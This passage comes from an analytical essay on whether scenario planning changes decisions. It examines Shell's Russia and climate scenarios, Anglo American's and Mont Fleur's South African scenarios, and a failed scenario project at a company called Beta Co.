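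Vecchiato tends to judge scenarios generously. He accepts that they prepared Shell for the 1973 oil crisis and counts the Brunei plant as part of that preparation, though Shell must have approved the plant years before its directors saw the crisis scenarios in September 1972.

His interviews also contain evidence against the method. One senior manager recalled that in the early 1990s the scenarios "increased our confidence" that liberalisation in Russia was irreversible. The 1992 global scenarios had included "Barricades", a world that resisted liberalisation, but by 1995 the planners thought the question was settled and assumed liberalisation in both new scenarios. They dropped the scenario that most resembled Putin's Russia while Shell was committing itself to the country.

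### Foreseeing and recognising

A planner's claim to have foreseen an event can be checked against a text written beforehand. The claim about recognition is that scenarios help managers interpret the first signs of an event. For example, two managers might read that police have arrested an oil magnate. One treats it as a quarrel between a rich man and the president, while the other, who has already worked through a scenario of growing state control, concludes that his own contract is in danger.

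De Geus drew on the Swedish neurobiologist David Ingvar, who held that the brain constantly makes and stores plans for possible futures and uses these "memories of the future" to decide which signals matter. De Geus went further, saying that people do not perceive a signal at all unless it fits a future they have already worked out. That cannot be right, since every oil company noticed the price fall of 1986. A more defensible claim is that people react faster to a signal when it fits such a future.

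This version of the claim can be tested because speed can be measured. A researcher would choose the sign and the response in advance, find companies in the same market with and without scenarios, and use dated meeting minutes to count the months from sign to response. If the companies with scenarios were no faster, the claim would fail.

Sakhalin is a rough test of whether scenario planning changed Shell's decisions. About twenty months passed between Khodorkovsky's arrest and Shell's first agreement with Gazprom, which is not obviously quick. Shell reached the second agreement in less than three months, but under threat of prosecution. ExxonMobil is a poor comparison because the Russian state company Rosneft already owned a fifth of Sakhalin I, so ExxonMobil had less need of a state partner. It may also have understood the government as well as Shell did and chosen to fight.

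Vecchiato mostly judges recognition by results, so the verdict depends on when the results are assessed. In 2007 analysts thought Shell had capitulated and ExxonMobil had protected its assets better. Ten years later the deal looked wise. In February 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Shell announced it was leaving the project.

He also writes that managers whose scenarios point to the wrong source of advantage will cling to wrong beliefs and adapt more slowly. That is sensible, but it means his theory fits both quick and slow companies, and nobody can tell in advance whether their scenarios point to the right source. He acknowledges that a single case can only suggest a theory, which others must test elsewhere.

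Shell's own wording is even harder to test. Its 2013 book credits scenarios with having, most often, "implicitly informed the fundamental mindsets" behind decisions, a claim that no document could contradict. On its current website, Shell claims less, saying that scenario thinking may influence its strategy "as one of many inputs". The Sakhalin case supports roughly this weaker claim. Shell's managers had discussed a hostile Russian state before they faced one, but there is no good evidence that this made them act sooner than they would have anyway.

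## Climate change in Shell's scenarios

Shell used its oil scenarios to warn managers about events that could upset the company's plans, whereas climate change was a danger that its own products helped cause. Burning oil, gas or coal releases carbon dioxide, so an effective response would mean selling less of all three. Shell's staff described the danger in detail from the mid-1980s, but the company went on investing mainly in oil and gas.

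### What Shell's scientists and planners wrote

Shell funded climate research well before its planners took up the subject. According to *Lost Decade* (Green, 2023), it gave £10,000 to help found the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in 1972, and in 1977 it helped fund a workshop on the carbon cycle. Green drew on 201 documents gathered by Vatan Hüzeir, a Dutch climate activist.

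The study that critics cite most often exists in several versions. Jefferson dates the first version to 28 November 1985, further work to April 1986 and wider circulation to May 1988. When journalists published the 1988 version thirty years later, a Shell spokesman would neither confirm nor deny that the documents were genuine, according to Scientific American's *Shell Grappled with Climate Change 20 Years Ago, Documents Show*. Jefferson's account matches the dates on the title page, so there is little reason to doubt it.

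That version, *The Greenhouse Effect*, was marked confidential. In it, Jacobs, Griffiths and colleagues (1988) expected the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air to double by the third quarter of the twenty-first century if the trend continued. In climate models, this doubling warmed the planet by 1.3 to 3.3°C, and other gases would add to the warming. They warned that by the time anyone could detect the warming, "it could be too late to take effective countermeasures". But they judged that the slow pace of change "does not necessitate immediate remedial action", and asked for more research on policy and energy choices.

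They also worked out that Shell's fuels caused 4 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide from combustion. Oil accounted for 80 per cent of Shell's share, gas for 12 and coal for 8. But they gave less than two pages to what this meant for Shell. They listed possible laws, changes in demand and openings in alternative fuels and forestry, but did not estimate how much oil the company might fail to sell. They thought any worldwide cut in fossil fuel use "most unlikely" because, they reasoned, a country that acted alone would bear the whole cost while the rest of the world shared the benefit.

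Shell's planners took up the subject at about the same time. Jefferson writes that Shell's British company gave a section of its October 1986 scenario book to weather and climate. In *Scenarios 1989–2010* (1989), Group Planning made carbon dioxide emissions a key difference between two global futures. Environmental pressure reshaped industry in "Sustainable World", while economic rivalry came first in "Global Mercantilism".

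By 2010 the two worlds would have almost the same amount of carbon dioxide in the air, despite great efforts in Sustainable World. The planners compared the task to turning a supertanker, and extended both scenarios to 2050 to show the difference. By 2050 emissions would have fallen to about their 1972 level in Sustainable World and almost doubled in Global Mercantilism. The planners expected refugees from poor countries to cross borders in numbers no government could stop, and added that "Civilisation could prove a fragile thing." Some further warming was a better example of a predetermined element than the 1973 oil shortage, because no government could quickly remove the carbon dioxide already in the air.

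The scenario books of the 1990s were uneven. In 1992 the planners described a future in which, by 2020, solar panels and other renewables could generate electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels in many places, which is what happened. Jefferson found less about energy transitions in the summary of the 1995 set. Shell (1998) imagined violent storms hitting the east coast of the United States in 2010 and campaigners then suing the government and the fossil fuel companies for neglecting "what scientists (including their own) have been saying for years". American cities and states later sued oil companies, and Green counted at least 20 such cases by March 2023.

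The 1998 planners also calculated how much fossil fuel people could burn before carbon dioxide passed a chosen ceiling. Climate Files' *1998 Shell Internal TINA Group Scenarios 1998-2020 Report*, a summary by an archive of industry documents, puts that ceiling at 650 parts per million. By the planners' calculation, burning the known reserves of oil and gas would keep carbon dioxide below the ceiling, but burning the coal would not.

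A ceiling of 650 parts per million left room for the carbon dioxide concentration, then just under 370, to rise by about 280. A ceiling of 450, the level that scientists later associated with a 2°C limit, would have left room for a rise of about 80. Researchers at the time were studying ceilings both above and below 650, so the choice of 650 does not prove bias. But it allowed the planners to take climate change seriously and still conclude that Shell could sell all the oil and gas it had found.

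### What the scenario archive can prove

In *Ghost in a Shell*, Andersson reports that the scenario archive at Oxford contains almost no mention of the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels before the late 1980s. The 1988 report is also missing from it. She concludes that the archive neither shows that Shell tried to dismiss early warnings nor rules it out.

The report's absence from the archive is less suspicious than it sounds. The archive is Wack's collection, and he had retired six years before Shell issued the 1988 version. Andersson attributes the report to Group Planning, but its title page names the Health, Safety and Environment Division, which prepared it for an environmental committee, so the planners may never have filed it. They did know about the greenhouse effect, since the working group cites a Group Planning paper suggesting that awareness of it could make people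 more favourable to nuclear power.

The absence of climate change from Shell's early scenarios is more informative. Shell was paying for research on the carbon cycle in 1977, when its planners were writing at length about coal, nuclear and solar power. Andersson has the better explanation of why climate did not enter the scenarios for another decade. The planners were mainly worried about governments, OPEC and public opposition, and carbon dioxide did not yet threaten Shell through any of them.

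### Platforms, coal mines and oil sands

In 1989, three years after Norway's parliament approved development of the Troll gas field, Shell redesigned a $3 billion platform for it. The original design put the platform 30 metres above the sea. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big oil companies united to fight regulations* (2015), Shell raised that height by a metre or two, citing rising sea levels.

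We know the date of this decision, the sum involved and the reason the company gave at the time, which is more than we know about the cancelled refineries of 1973. It is good evidence that engineers used climate science but poor evidence that the scenarios influenced the decision, because an engineer needs only an estimate of sea level, not a story about refugees and trade wars. *A Crack in the Shell* (2018), by the Center for International Environmental Law, contrasts the redesign with the 1988 working group's view that Shell had little need to move its installations. The two are compatible, because a company can build a dyke around a refinery decades later but can't easily raise a platform once it stands in the sea.

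The sale of Shell's coal mines is the best candidate for a business decision that followed from the scenarios. Shell had built up coal interests in the United States, Canada, Australia and South Africa after the 1973 shock. In 1998 its planners concluded that coal would break the carbon budget, and in 1999 the company put its mines up for sale. Green reports that the chairman, Cor Herkströter, linked the sale to the company's wish to embrace "decarbonisation". But coal had been the smallest of Shell's three fuels by emissions, and a company disappointed with its mines might have sold them anyway and given the same reason. Shell's accounts for the coal business would help settle the question. The sale also cut Shell's emissions by more than the world's, because selling a mine does not close it.

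Shell spent far more on oil and gas. According to a Guardian article reposted by Camden Cyclists (2019), it put many billions of dollars into Arctic exploration and Canadian tar sands, whose oil takes a lot of energy to extract. In 2016, 24 years after its planners had described a future with cheap solar power, Shell set up a New Energies division. Its budget was under $300 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the $30 billion a year that Shell spent on oil and gas, according to another repost of the newspaper's reporting (Shannon, 2017).

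### Scenarios for the public

Shell publicly acknowledged the danger of climate change in *Climate of Concern*, an educational film it made in 1991. The Correspondent's *Shell made a film about climate change in 1991* reports that the film warned of floods, famines and climate refugees, and said the science had the support of "a uniquely broad consensus of scientists".

Shell also came to use its scenarios to communicate with outsiders. It restricted the 1998 set to its own staff for about a year, and planned to use it afterwards in booklets, keynote speeches and workshops for interest groups. In the summary of the next set, *People and Connections*, the planners wrote that scenarios "are not prophecies or preferences".

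By 2008 Shell's chief executive, Jeroen van der Veer, publicly preferred one of the company's scenarios. That year Shell published "Scramble", in which countries compete for fuel and deal with emissions late, and "Blueprints", in which they cooperate earlier. He wrote in the foreword, on behalf of Shell, that the Blueprints outcomes offered "the best hope for a sustainable future". He may well have meant it, but the choice also suited a company with a lot of gas to sell, because a price on carbon hurts coal first. Three years later, in the foreword to *Signals & Signposts*, Shell argued that natural gas "must make a growing contribution".

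Readers easily mistook the published scenarios for forecasts. In one of Shell's 2013 New Lens scenarios, gas became the world's main source of energy by the 2030s, and in the other, solar power did so by about 2070. Sustainable Brands presented the scenarios as a prediction in its headline, *Shell's ‘New Lens Scenarios’ Predict Near-Zero Global Carbon Emissions by 2100*.

Other critics read the same scenarios as a statement of Shell's intentions. A press report reposted by Simeon (2015), in *Petrochemical giant Shell accused of strategy risking catastrophic climate change*, criticized Shell for guiding its business with a document that assumed the world would miss the 2°C limit. This is partly unfair, since scenarios that left out that possibility would be propaganda. But Shell encouraged the confusion by calling the scenarios a test of its strategy while also using them to recommend policies.

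In 2018 Shell published its Sky scenario, which it described as "a technically possible but challenging pathway" to the goals of the Paris Agreement. In an article among the Shell documents that House Oversight Democrats released, a journalist says the scenario team offered him £2,000 for a fifteen-minute talk and a group exercise at a conference about Sky and generational change.

Sky was much more ambitious than Shell's own plans. In the cautionary note attached to the scenario, Shell told investors that it had no immediate plans to move to a net-zero portfolio over its investment horizon of ten to twenty years. Companies write such notes partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but a reader can't credit a scenario with shaping Shell's investments when Shell warns that it has not adopted the scenario as a plan. In *Signals & Signposts*, by contrast, Shell claimed that its 2008 scenarios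 had "influenced our own strategic direction", but did not name a project. Shell's 2025 set still included one future, "Horizon", in which the world reaches net zero by 2050, alongside two in which it does not.

### Courts and replies

Lawyers in the American cases use oil companies' internal documents, including their warnings, as evidence, as earlier lawyers did against tobacco companies. In May 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent from their 2019 level by 2030, in a case brought by the environmental group Milieudefensie. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024, although it accepted that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions. An English judge dismissed a separate claim against Shell's directors in 2023. These rulings concerned legal duties, so they do not settle whether any scenario changed an investment. The lawsuits also give companies a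 reason to stop writing frank scenarios, which would make future scenario planning harder to study.

Shell says, in a reply Green prints in full, that it released the 1991 film widely, has argued for carbon trading for thirty years and publicly supported the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. It also denies having had any unique knowledge of climate change. That is a fair answer to the charge of secrecy, at least from 1991 onwards, but not to the charge that Shell knew about climate change and carried on.

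Jefferson defends the planners on different grounds. He attributes their doubts about renewables in the 1970s to real limits, such as intermittent supply and the large areas of land or sea that wind and solar power need, rather than to opposition to an energy transition. He also concedes that companies and governments have yet to heed some of the signals in past scenarios.

### Capture or ordinary business?

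Evidence of capture at Shell would be a warning that staff knew about and discussed but that managers never allowed to count against the core business. Shell's decisions roughly fit this pattern when sorted by how much acting on the warning would have cost the company.

| Decision | Cost of acting on the warning | What Shell did |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the Troll platform, 1989 | Slightly more construction | Raised it |
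| Coal mines, 1999 | A minor business | Put them up for sale |
| Carbon taxes on its own platforms, 2015 | Lower profits from oil and gas | Supported carbon taxes in general, lobbied for exemptions |
| Tar sands and Arctic exploration | Future oil production | Invested billions |

One simpler explanation is that customers wanted oil and Shell made money by supplying it. In 1973 a manager who ignored the warning risked building a refinery that would lose money for Shell. With climate change most of the loss falls on other people, so a company could believe *The Greenhouse Effect* and still find it profitable to drill. Shell's record profit of $40 billion, announced in 2023, shows how much money that choice could make.

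Governments had also done little to make polluters pay. The 1988 working group had expected this, and for a long time it was largely right. Suppose, with invented figures, that an oil project would earn $3 billion in Global Mercantilism and lose $2 billion in Sustainable World. Directors who gave Sustainable World a 30 per cent chance would expect a gain of 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2, or $1.5 billion. They would turn the project down only if they thought Sustainable World more than 60 per cent likely. Directors could therefore weigh the warning honestly and still approve every project in the last row of the table.

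Scepticism is a weaker explanation. It could account for some caution in 1986, when scientists had not yet detected the warming, but not for the decisions Shell made after telling schools that scientists agreed.

The lack of climate policy also explains less about Shell's decisions when Shell helped to prevent such policy. Green reports that from 1989 to 1998 Shell belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group that promoted denial of climate science and tried to undermine the United Nations' scientific panel. Shell joined in the same year that its planners wrote Sustainable World. Its decentralised structure may partly explain this, since the American company could join a lobby without asking planners in London. Shell replies that it belongs to industry associations for many reasons and does not share all their views. That is a plausible explanation for a year or two of membership,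 but less plausible for nine years.

The clearest sign of incentives at work dates from 1979, when Frank Pecchioli, who ran Shell's coal business, commented on the draft of an international study, partly funded by Shell, that argued for tripling coal production. He asked for a "more positive tone", and where the draft mentioned carbon dioxide near the beginning he wrote "CARBON DIOXIDE SO EARLY?" It is unsurprising that a coal manager wanted a favourable report, but officials and executives later read the published study, which concluded that what scientists knew about carbon dioxide did not justify delaying the expansion of coal.

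Profitable demand and weak policy are enough to explain most of Shell's investment, but capture better explains the lobbying and the editing. The public record shows that the climate scenarios changed what Shell discussed and how it presented itself, but not that they changed its business decisions, except possibly on coal. The papers directors used to approve the tar sands projects could show whether capture also affected investment. If those papers include a test against a world like Sustainable World, the directors considered the warning and bet against it. If nobody ran that test, ordinary commercial judgement would be a much less convincing explanation, because Shell had been telling managers since 1972 to check their strategies against scenarios.

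## South Africa's High Road and Mont Fleur scenarios

Scenario planners also claim a part in ending apartheid, the system under which South Africa's white minority ruled the country and segregated its people by race. The National Party government banned the main liberation movement, the African National Congress (ANC), in 1960. President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban and freed Nelson Mandela in February 1990, and the ANC won the first election open to all races in 1994. Admirers credit a mining company's scenarios with preparing the government to negotiate, and another set, which members of rival groups wrote together, with steering the ANC away from ruinous economic policies.

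### Anglo American's two roads

In the mid-1980s the mining group Anglo American accounted for about 54 per cent of the value of the Johannesburg stock exchange. The company's executives had lost faith in forecasts of metal prices and invited Pierre Wack, who was leaving Shell, to address the board. Wack advised the company until 1995. Gavin Relly, the chief executive, asked Clem Sunter, the secretary of the executive committee, to adapt Wack's method. The fullest account is Ilbury's 2025 article *Beyond the State*, for which he interviewed Sunter and Roelf Meyer, a former National Party minister. Ilbury had written a book with Sunter, so he is not disinterested.

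Sunter's team started from "rules of the game", which resemble Wack's predetermined elements. The team expected the government to keep its military advantage, but violence in the cities to rise. It expected apartheid laws to end because an industrial economy could not work with them. It also expected the government to reject foreign demands for a quick and almost unconditional surrender. The team was uncertain how each side would use its power, which economic policies would follow, and how far other countries would isolate South Africa.

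On the High Road, the parties negotiated, sanctions stayed light, and a smaller government shared power with the regions. On the Low Road, the government delayed change by co-opting some of its opponents, sanctions tightened, and the country became a "Fortress South Africa" and finally a "waste land". Galer (2004), in *Scenarios of change in South Africa*, points out that these were choices as well as scenarios. Some of Sunter's listeners could decide whether to negotiate, whereas Shell had no say in what oil exporters did. The team openly recommended the High Road and expected it to bring growth of nearly 10 per cent a year by the mid-1990s. South Africa has never come close to that rate since, so the scenario was a poor guide to what a settlement would bring.

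In June 1986 Mangosuthu Buthelezi, leader of the Zulu movement Inkatha, invited Sunter to speak in Durban, and more than twenty companies asked for briefings the next morning. Sunter's team then gave about 230 talks to 25,000 to 30,000 people. His 1987 book sold more than 80,000 copies. He also spoke to the security forces and to the Broederbond, a secret society with great influence in the government. Ilbury does not name a mine or an investment that Anglo American changed because of the scenarios.

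### Whether the government listened

The most important talk was in November 1986, when Sunter briefed President P. W. Botha and his cabinet. Sunter recalled that Botha turned to de Klerk, then a minister, and asked, "Is this guy for real?" De Klerk said yes and added that Sunter should speak to the police, the army and members of parliament.

Later accounts disagree about who attended the meeting. Galer, citing a private message from Sunter, says Sunter addressed senior ANC politicians that month, although the ANC was then illegal and many of its leaders were in exile. Rhodes University's *Clem Sunter* describes him briefing de Klerk and his cabinet in 1986, but de Klerk had no cabinet until 1989. In a statement after Sunter's death, his family also named Botha's cabinet, so that version is the most likely. Minutes of the meeting would show what the ministers asked and whether they decided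 anything.

Meyer is the best witness for the scenarios' influence. As deputy minister of law and order he helped run the state of emergency, and he later led the National Party's side in negotiations with the ANC. He told Ilbury that the scenarios "helped tremendously to redirect the mindset of government", and he counted them among the most important causes of his change of mind. Unlike a scenario planner, he had no method to promote, but he was speaking almost forty years later, to a colleague of Sunter's.

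Botha stayed in office until 1989 without lifting the ban on the ANC. De Klerk decided to negotiate openly more than three years after the briefing, and he gave other reasons for doing so. In an account published by the Federation of World Peace and Love, he wrote that the peace settlement in Angola and Namibia had shown the government it could protect its main interests by negotiating. The "critically important" factor, he wrote, was the collapse of communism in 1989, which removed the government's chief strategic fear. In a 2004 speech that Ilbury quotes, de Klerk called the scenarios fascinating but used them to show how hard it is to predict the future.

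When Sunter died, his friend Frans Cronje gave a more generous account in The Common Sense's *Clem Sunter, Who Helped Shepherd South Africa’s Transition To Democracy, Has Died* (2026). Cronje says de Klerk described the scenarios as instrumental in persuading people inside his government. De Klerk may have said so, but his own published words are stronger evidence.

The government was also under pressure that did not come from the scenarios. By 1985 foreign debt exceeded half of national income, and in 1986 the United States imposed wide sanctions. Adam and Moodley (1993), in *Forecasting Scenarios for South-Africa*, attribute the settlement to a balance of forces in which neither side could defeat the other. Freund, in *Swimming Against the Tide*, a history of the ANC's economic policy, reports that Mandela began talking to senior government figures after his move to Pollsmoor Prison in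 1982. Mandela had been pursuing a settlement for years when he met Sunter in early January 1990. According to Daily Investor, he wanted to discuss with Sunter how a country could succeed in the world economy.

Anglo American had also taken a side before its scenarios became public. In August 1985 Botha gave a speech that dashed hopes of reform. *When Anglo met the ANC in Lusaka* (Financial Mail, 2022) reports that the speech disappointed the company's leaders but did not surprise them. Relly then led a group of businessmen to Zambia to meet the exiled ANC, and Botha publicly accused him of disloyalty. The High Road was therefore partly a way to present a policy Relly already favoured.

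Sunter himself never claimed to have triggered the transition, and the evidence supports that modest view. The scenarios gave some officials a new way to talk about negotiating and may have changed Meyer's mind, but nobody has traced a National Party government decision to them.

### The Mont Fleur workshops

The Mont Fleur exercise, named after a conference centre near Cape Town, began after the ban on the ANC had ended. In mid-1991 Pieter le Roux, an economist at the University of the Western Cape, was asked to organise yet another conference on the economy. He and the political scientist Vincent Maphai decided to write scenarios instead. A German political foundation, the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, and the Swiss Development Agency paid for the work, and Adam Kahane, who led global scenario work at Shell in London, ran the workshops. *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992) reprints the team's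 text with a later introduction by Kahane. It was published by Global Business Network, the consultancy that also promoted the story of Wack and the oil shock.

The 22 team members included Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni of the ANC's economics department, an economist from the rival Pan Africanist Congress, trade unionists, academics, a Chamber of Mines official and the chairman of a retail group. They took part as individuals, not as representatives of their organisations. The organisers described the group as left of centre. The list contains no politician from the National Party, which was in government and negotiating with the ANC, and Kahane regretted that nobody from Inkatha took part.

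The team began with 30 possible stories, cut them to nine, and reached four by the end of its second meeting. Members could attack a story as implausible but not as undesirable. Under this rule, the team rejected as implausible a story in which the Chinese army helped to liberate South Africa. The rule also let an ANC member propose "Growth through Repression", a story modelled on Chile that he could hardly have raised at a party meeting. The final four stories correspond to different answers to three successive questions: whether the parties would reach a settlement, whether the transition would be quick and decisive, and whether the new government's policies would be sustainable.

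- **Ostrich:** talks fail, and the government rules with "moderate" allies against mass resistance.
- **Lame Duck:** a settlement brings a long coalition full of vetoes, which satisfies nobody and leaves investors waiting.
- **Icarus:** a popular new government spends far more than it earns. The economy booms, then crashes, and authoritarian rule may follow.
- **Flight of the Flamingos:** a decisive settlement and careful budgets bring slow growth at first, then an average of nearly 5 per cent a year.

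The team wrote Ostrich, its scenario of failed negotiations, ten days after the March 1992 referendum in which white voters overwhelmingly backed reform. Most observers at the time expected an interim government within months, but the negotiations soon broke down. The team launched the scenarios in August, after the breakdown, so a draft from March would be better evidence of foresight.

A newspaper published the scenarios as a supplement, and team members presented them to more than fifty groups, including the National Party and the leaders of the ANC and the Pan Africanist Congress. De Klerk responded, "I am not an Ostrich." The remark shows that he knew of the Ostrich scenario, but he had opened negotiations two years earlier.

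### The ANC's economic policy

Claims for Mont Fleur's influence grew over time. In his introduction, written after the 1994 election, Kahane said that the ideas were not new and that the results were "subtle". In *Learning from Experience* (Kahane 2010), published by his consultancy Reos Partners, which sells similar exercises, he wrote that Mont Fleur had helped to change the ANC's economic thinking and "to avert an economic disaster".

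His evidence is better than most of Shell's. Manuel and Mboweni presented the scenarios to the ANC's leaders, including Mandela and Joe Slovo, the chairman of the Communist Party. Icarus contradicted a common view among them that a new government could simply take money from rich whites and give it to poor blacks. When some objected, Slovo cited the failures of socialist programmes and said they should take Icarus seriously. Manuel later became finance minister and Mboweni governor of the central bank. In 1996 the government adopted GEAR, a programme of strict budgets. Mboweni told bankers in 1999, "We are not Icarus". A year later Manuel said there was no "straight line" from Mont Fleur to GEAR, but that "a fair amount" of the programme went back to Mont Fleur.

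In this case, the decision makers name the scenarios as an influence, and the date of the decision is known. Manuel's answer is credible partly because he claims little.

Kahane also links the workshops to the end of the deadlock in the constitutional talks. Derek Keys, de Klerk's finance minister, attended a fourth workshop and shared a briefing on the economy that he had just given the cabinet. Kahane quotes the journalist Patti Waldmeir, who wrote that Keys briefed Manuel, and Manuel briefed Mandela, who became frightened and decided to break the deadlock. Waldmeir does not mention Mont Fleur in this passage. If she was describing the same briefing, Keys's account of the economy moved Mandela, and the workshop contributed by bringing Keys and Manuel together.

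Freund gives good reasons to think that the ANC was already changing. Thabo Mbeki, later president, had argued against socialist wording in ANC documents since the late 1970s. Mboweni met South African finance officials in Switzerland in 1989. In November 1991, four months before the Mont Fleur team finished its third workshop, Mandela launched a research group on economic policy with a brief that Freund calls "strikingly conservative". When that group, led by left-wing economists, proposed a larger role for the state, the ANC dropped its work. Freund had belonged to a related group of economists and sympathises with the side that lost, but he has no stake in how much credit scenario planners receive.

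Freund also undermines Kahane's description of ANC economic thinking as "tightly held". He writes that few ANC leaders had developed ideas about economic policy, and that they were busy with the constitution. An ANC meeting in Harare in 1990 had supported a leading role for the state, and the 1991 party conference largely avoided the subject. This makes it more plausible that a few workshops could influence policy, but also that many other conversations did.

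Several of those conversations are on record. Currency's *Mboweni, Mandela, Mobutu, and the shaping of South Africa’s economy* (2024), by Manuel's biographer Pippa Green, describes how Mboweni and Saki Macozoma, another Mont Fleur participant, rewrote Mandela's Davos speech to business leaders overnight to remove a defence of nationalisation. At Davos, the Chinese premier, Li Peng, asked Mandela why he wanted to nationalise companies when China was privatising them. According to Mboweni, Mandela repeated this at every ANC discussion of the economy. Manuel brought home worthless banknotes from Zaire and gave one each to Mbeki and Mboweni as a warning about inflation. City Press (2023) describes a meeting at which Mandela and his economic team faced the heads of the country's largest companies. The new government also inherited heavy debts, which would have limited any finance minister's spending.

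The ANC had also heard similar warnings from business. Between January 1991 and June 1992, the financial companies Nedcor and Old Mutual presented their own scenarios to more than 45,000 people, including de Klerk and members of the ANC's executive. They argued that economic reform could not wait for a political settlement. Galer judges their analysis more rigorous than that of Anglo American or Mont Fleur, yet their scenarios seem less well known among planners.

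The United Nations Development Programme funded the one evaluation that interviewed participants, edited by Bettye Pruitt in 2000. According to Galer's summary, the researchers distinguished the project's influence on team members, on the people they talked to, and on later ANC budget policy. They concluded that the project could be called "a spectacular success", but also that South Africa was full of such forums and might have produced the same kind of dialogue without it. They mainly interviewed people who had taken part and had reason to value the experience, and they made no comparison with ANC leaders who had stayed away. Galer planned interviews with people further from the project and left the question of influence open.

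Left-wing critics also think the scenarios mattered, but they consider the influence harmful. Sampie Terreblanche, an economic historian whom Galer quotes, saw them as part of a campaign by business to protect its privileges by warning against spending on the poor. His agreement with Kahane adds little evidence that the scenarios mattered, because a critic who believes that big business captured the ANC also has reason to make its methods look powerful.

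Mont Fleur gave two future policymakers a memorable argument for strict budgets and probably strengthened a view they were already forming. Nobody has shown whether GEAR would have been different without it. The team admitted that it could not say how much social spending would turn the Flamingos into Icarus, so Icarus could not determine a budget, and a minister could cite it against almost any increase.

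### A company's message and a shared one

Anglo American's method was quicker to spread. Sunter needed one clear choice and a 90-minute talk, and he did not need his audience to agree. He had also thought about how to make the choice bearable. He wrote that nobody could persuade people onto the High Road "by just frightening them", and his rules of the game assured ministers that they would not have to surrender unconditionally. But Anglo American stood to gain if they accepted his message. Like the British officials whom Shell warned about oil, listeners could reasonably ask whether the company would have said the same thing anyway.

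Joint authorship reduces that problem. Business leaders could be expected to warn the ANC against heavy spending whether or not it was dangerous. The same warning from Manuel and Mboweni, who belonged to the ANC, was better evidence that the danger was real, and it was harder for colleagues to dismiss as an opponent's tactic. Joint authorship also helped persuade business leaders, who Kahane says were reassured to hear left-wing economists describe Icarus.

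The team could write together because its members agreed on what would fail and left the rest open. Some hoped the Flamingos scenario would lead to socialism, and others hoped it would lead to a freer market. Rob Davies, a left-wing academic on the team, endorsed it because its gains might prepare the way for the deeper changes that socialists wanted. The group would probably have split if it had tried to agree on a long-term goal.

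The method took about a year and influenced its participants far more than people who only heard the result. Patrick Bond, another critic quoted by Galer, complained in 1993 that such exercises used "carefully handpicked participants" who cared more about reaching a deal than about good analysis. People who agree to spend several weekends with their opponents are probably more willing than most to change their minds. The effect on policy also depended on who later gained power. Freund writes that Cyril Ramaphosa, who proposed Manuel as the ANC's economics head, considered it a minor post. Had the ANC later chosen another finance minister, the same workshops might have had little effect on its policy.

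## A management team that rejected its scenarios, and what studies measure

In *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team* (2002), the management scholars Gerard Hodgkinson and George Wright described a scenario project of their own that failed. They thought that if only successes were published, companies would use the method where it could not help them. Their report of the failure is credible, but their explanation deserves more caution because they had a reason to blame the client.

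### Nine managers with no good option

The company, which Hodgkinson and Wright call Beta Co, depended on one main product, and new technology threatened to replace it. Before the scenario work began, they interviewed all nine members of the senior management team. Wright later quoted the interviews at length in *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008).

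The managers knew the company was in trouble. One said that if the company went on as it was, "in 10 years from now we won't be here". But they also distrusted the alternatives. Beta had made slow progress with a venture outside its usual business, and one manager called the team "a group of talented amateurs" in the fields it might enter.

The same people also gave reasons for not deciding. The manager who expected Beta to be gone in ten years said the choice belonged to the board, "not us". Another called the new venture necessary for the company's future but said there was "no real rush to adapt". A third feared that technology could kill the main product, perhaps as early as 2005, but thought Beta might not need to diversify if it came to dominate its current market.

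The team then wrote scenarios in which several technological changes that the managers regarded as predetermined eventually replaced Beta's main product. The managers devised other strategies, but none worked in every scenario, and the company carried on as before. Some of the team were openly sceptical of the exercise or withdrew from it, and the atmosphere became hostile. O'Keefe and Wright's *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions*, a later paper on a different company, describes Beta's chief executive as having a strong need for control. The scenarios undermined her belief that she could shape Beta's future, and Hodgkinson and Wright argue that her reaction made the rest of the team more defensive.

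Management scholars call this kind of paralysis strategic inertia. Perini (2024) defines it as top managers' failure to reorient a company when changes around it have made its present position unfit for the future. Hodgkinson and Wright explained Beta's inertia with a 1977 theory by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. According to the theory, how people respond to a stressful decision depends on what they believe about their options.

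| What the decision maker believes | Likely response |
|---|---|
| The present course is safe | Carry on, with little search for information |
| The present course is dangerous, but a safe alternative is available | Switch to the alternative |
| Every known course is dangerous, but a better one probably exists and there is time to find it | Search carefully ("vigilance") |
| A better course probably exists, but there is no time to find it | High stress and no proper search ("hypervigilance") |
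| Every course is dangerous and nothing better exists | Avoid the decision ("defensive avoidance") |

Defensive avoidance takes three forms: people delay, pass the responsibility to someone else, or exaggerate the advantages of what they are already doing and play down its dangers. Hodgkinson and Wright found all three in the Beta interviews. They argue that the scenarios then confirmed the danger without showing a way to avoid it, which raised the managers' stress and strengthened their defences.

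The interviews are good evidence that the team was avoiding the decision. But they took place before anyone wrote a scenario, so they cannot show that the scenarios made the avoidance worse. Some statements that the theory counts as avoidance may also have been true. For example, if the board really controlled diversification, a manager who said so was describing how the company worked. A team that tests its alternatives, finds none robust and keeps its current strategy has arguably used its scenarios correctly.

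The best evidence against that charitable reading is how little the managers had tried to find out, since managers calmly waiting for a better option would have been looking for one. One admitted that they did not know enough about their main customers' aims, and another said that Beta could always buy whatever skills it needed.

Beta's managers believed in the danger, but they lacked a course of action they had confidence in, and the scenarios did not give them one. It is not clear that self-interest held them back, because staying put threatened their jobs at least as much as moving did.

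### Were the consultants to blame?

In his 2006 paper *Completing the Practice Turn in Strategy Research*, the Oxford scholar Richard Whittington proposed a different way to look at such cases. He distinguished what people do when they make strategy, the tools and routines they use, and who they are. Applied to Beta, this approach examines the consultants' practice as well as the managers' psychology, and Whittington thought the consultants' practice explained the failure. Hodgkinson and Wright replied in the same journal, under a title that called such readings "secondary misinterpretations" of their case, and Whittington answered them.

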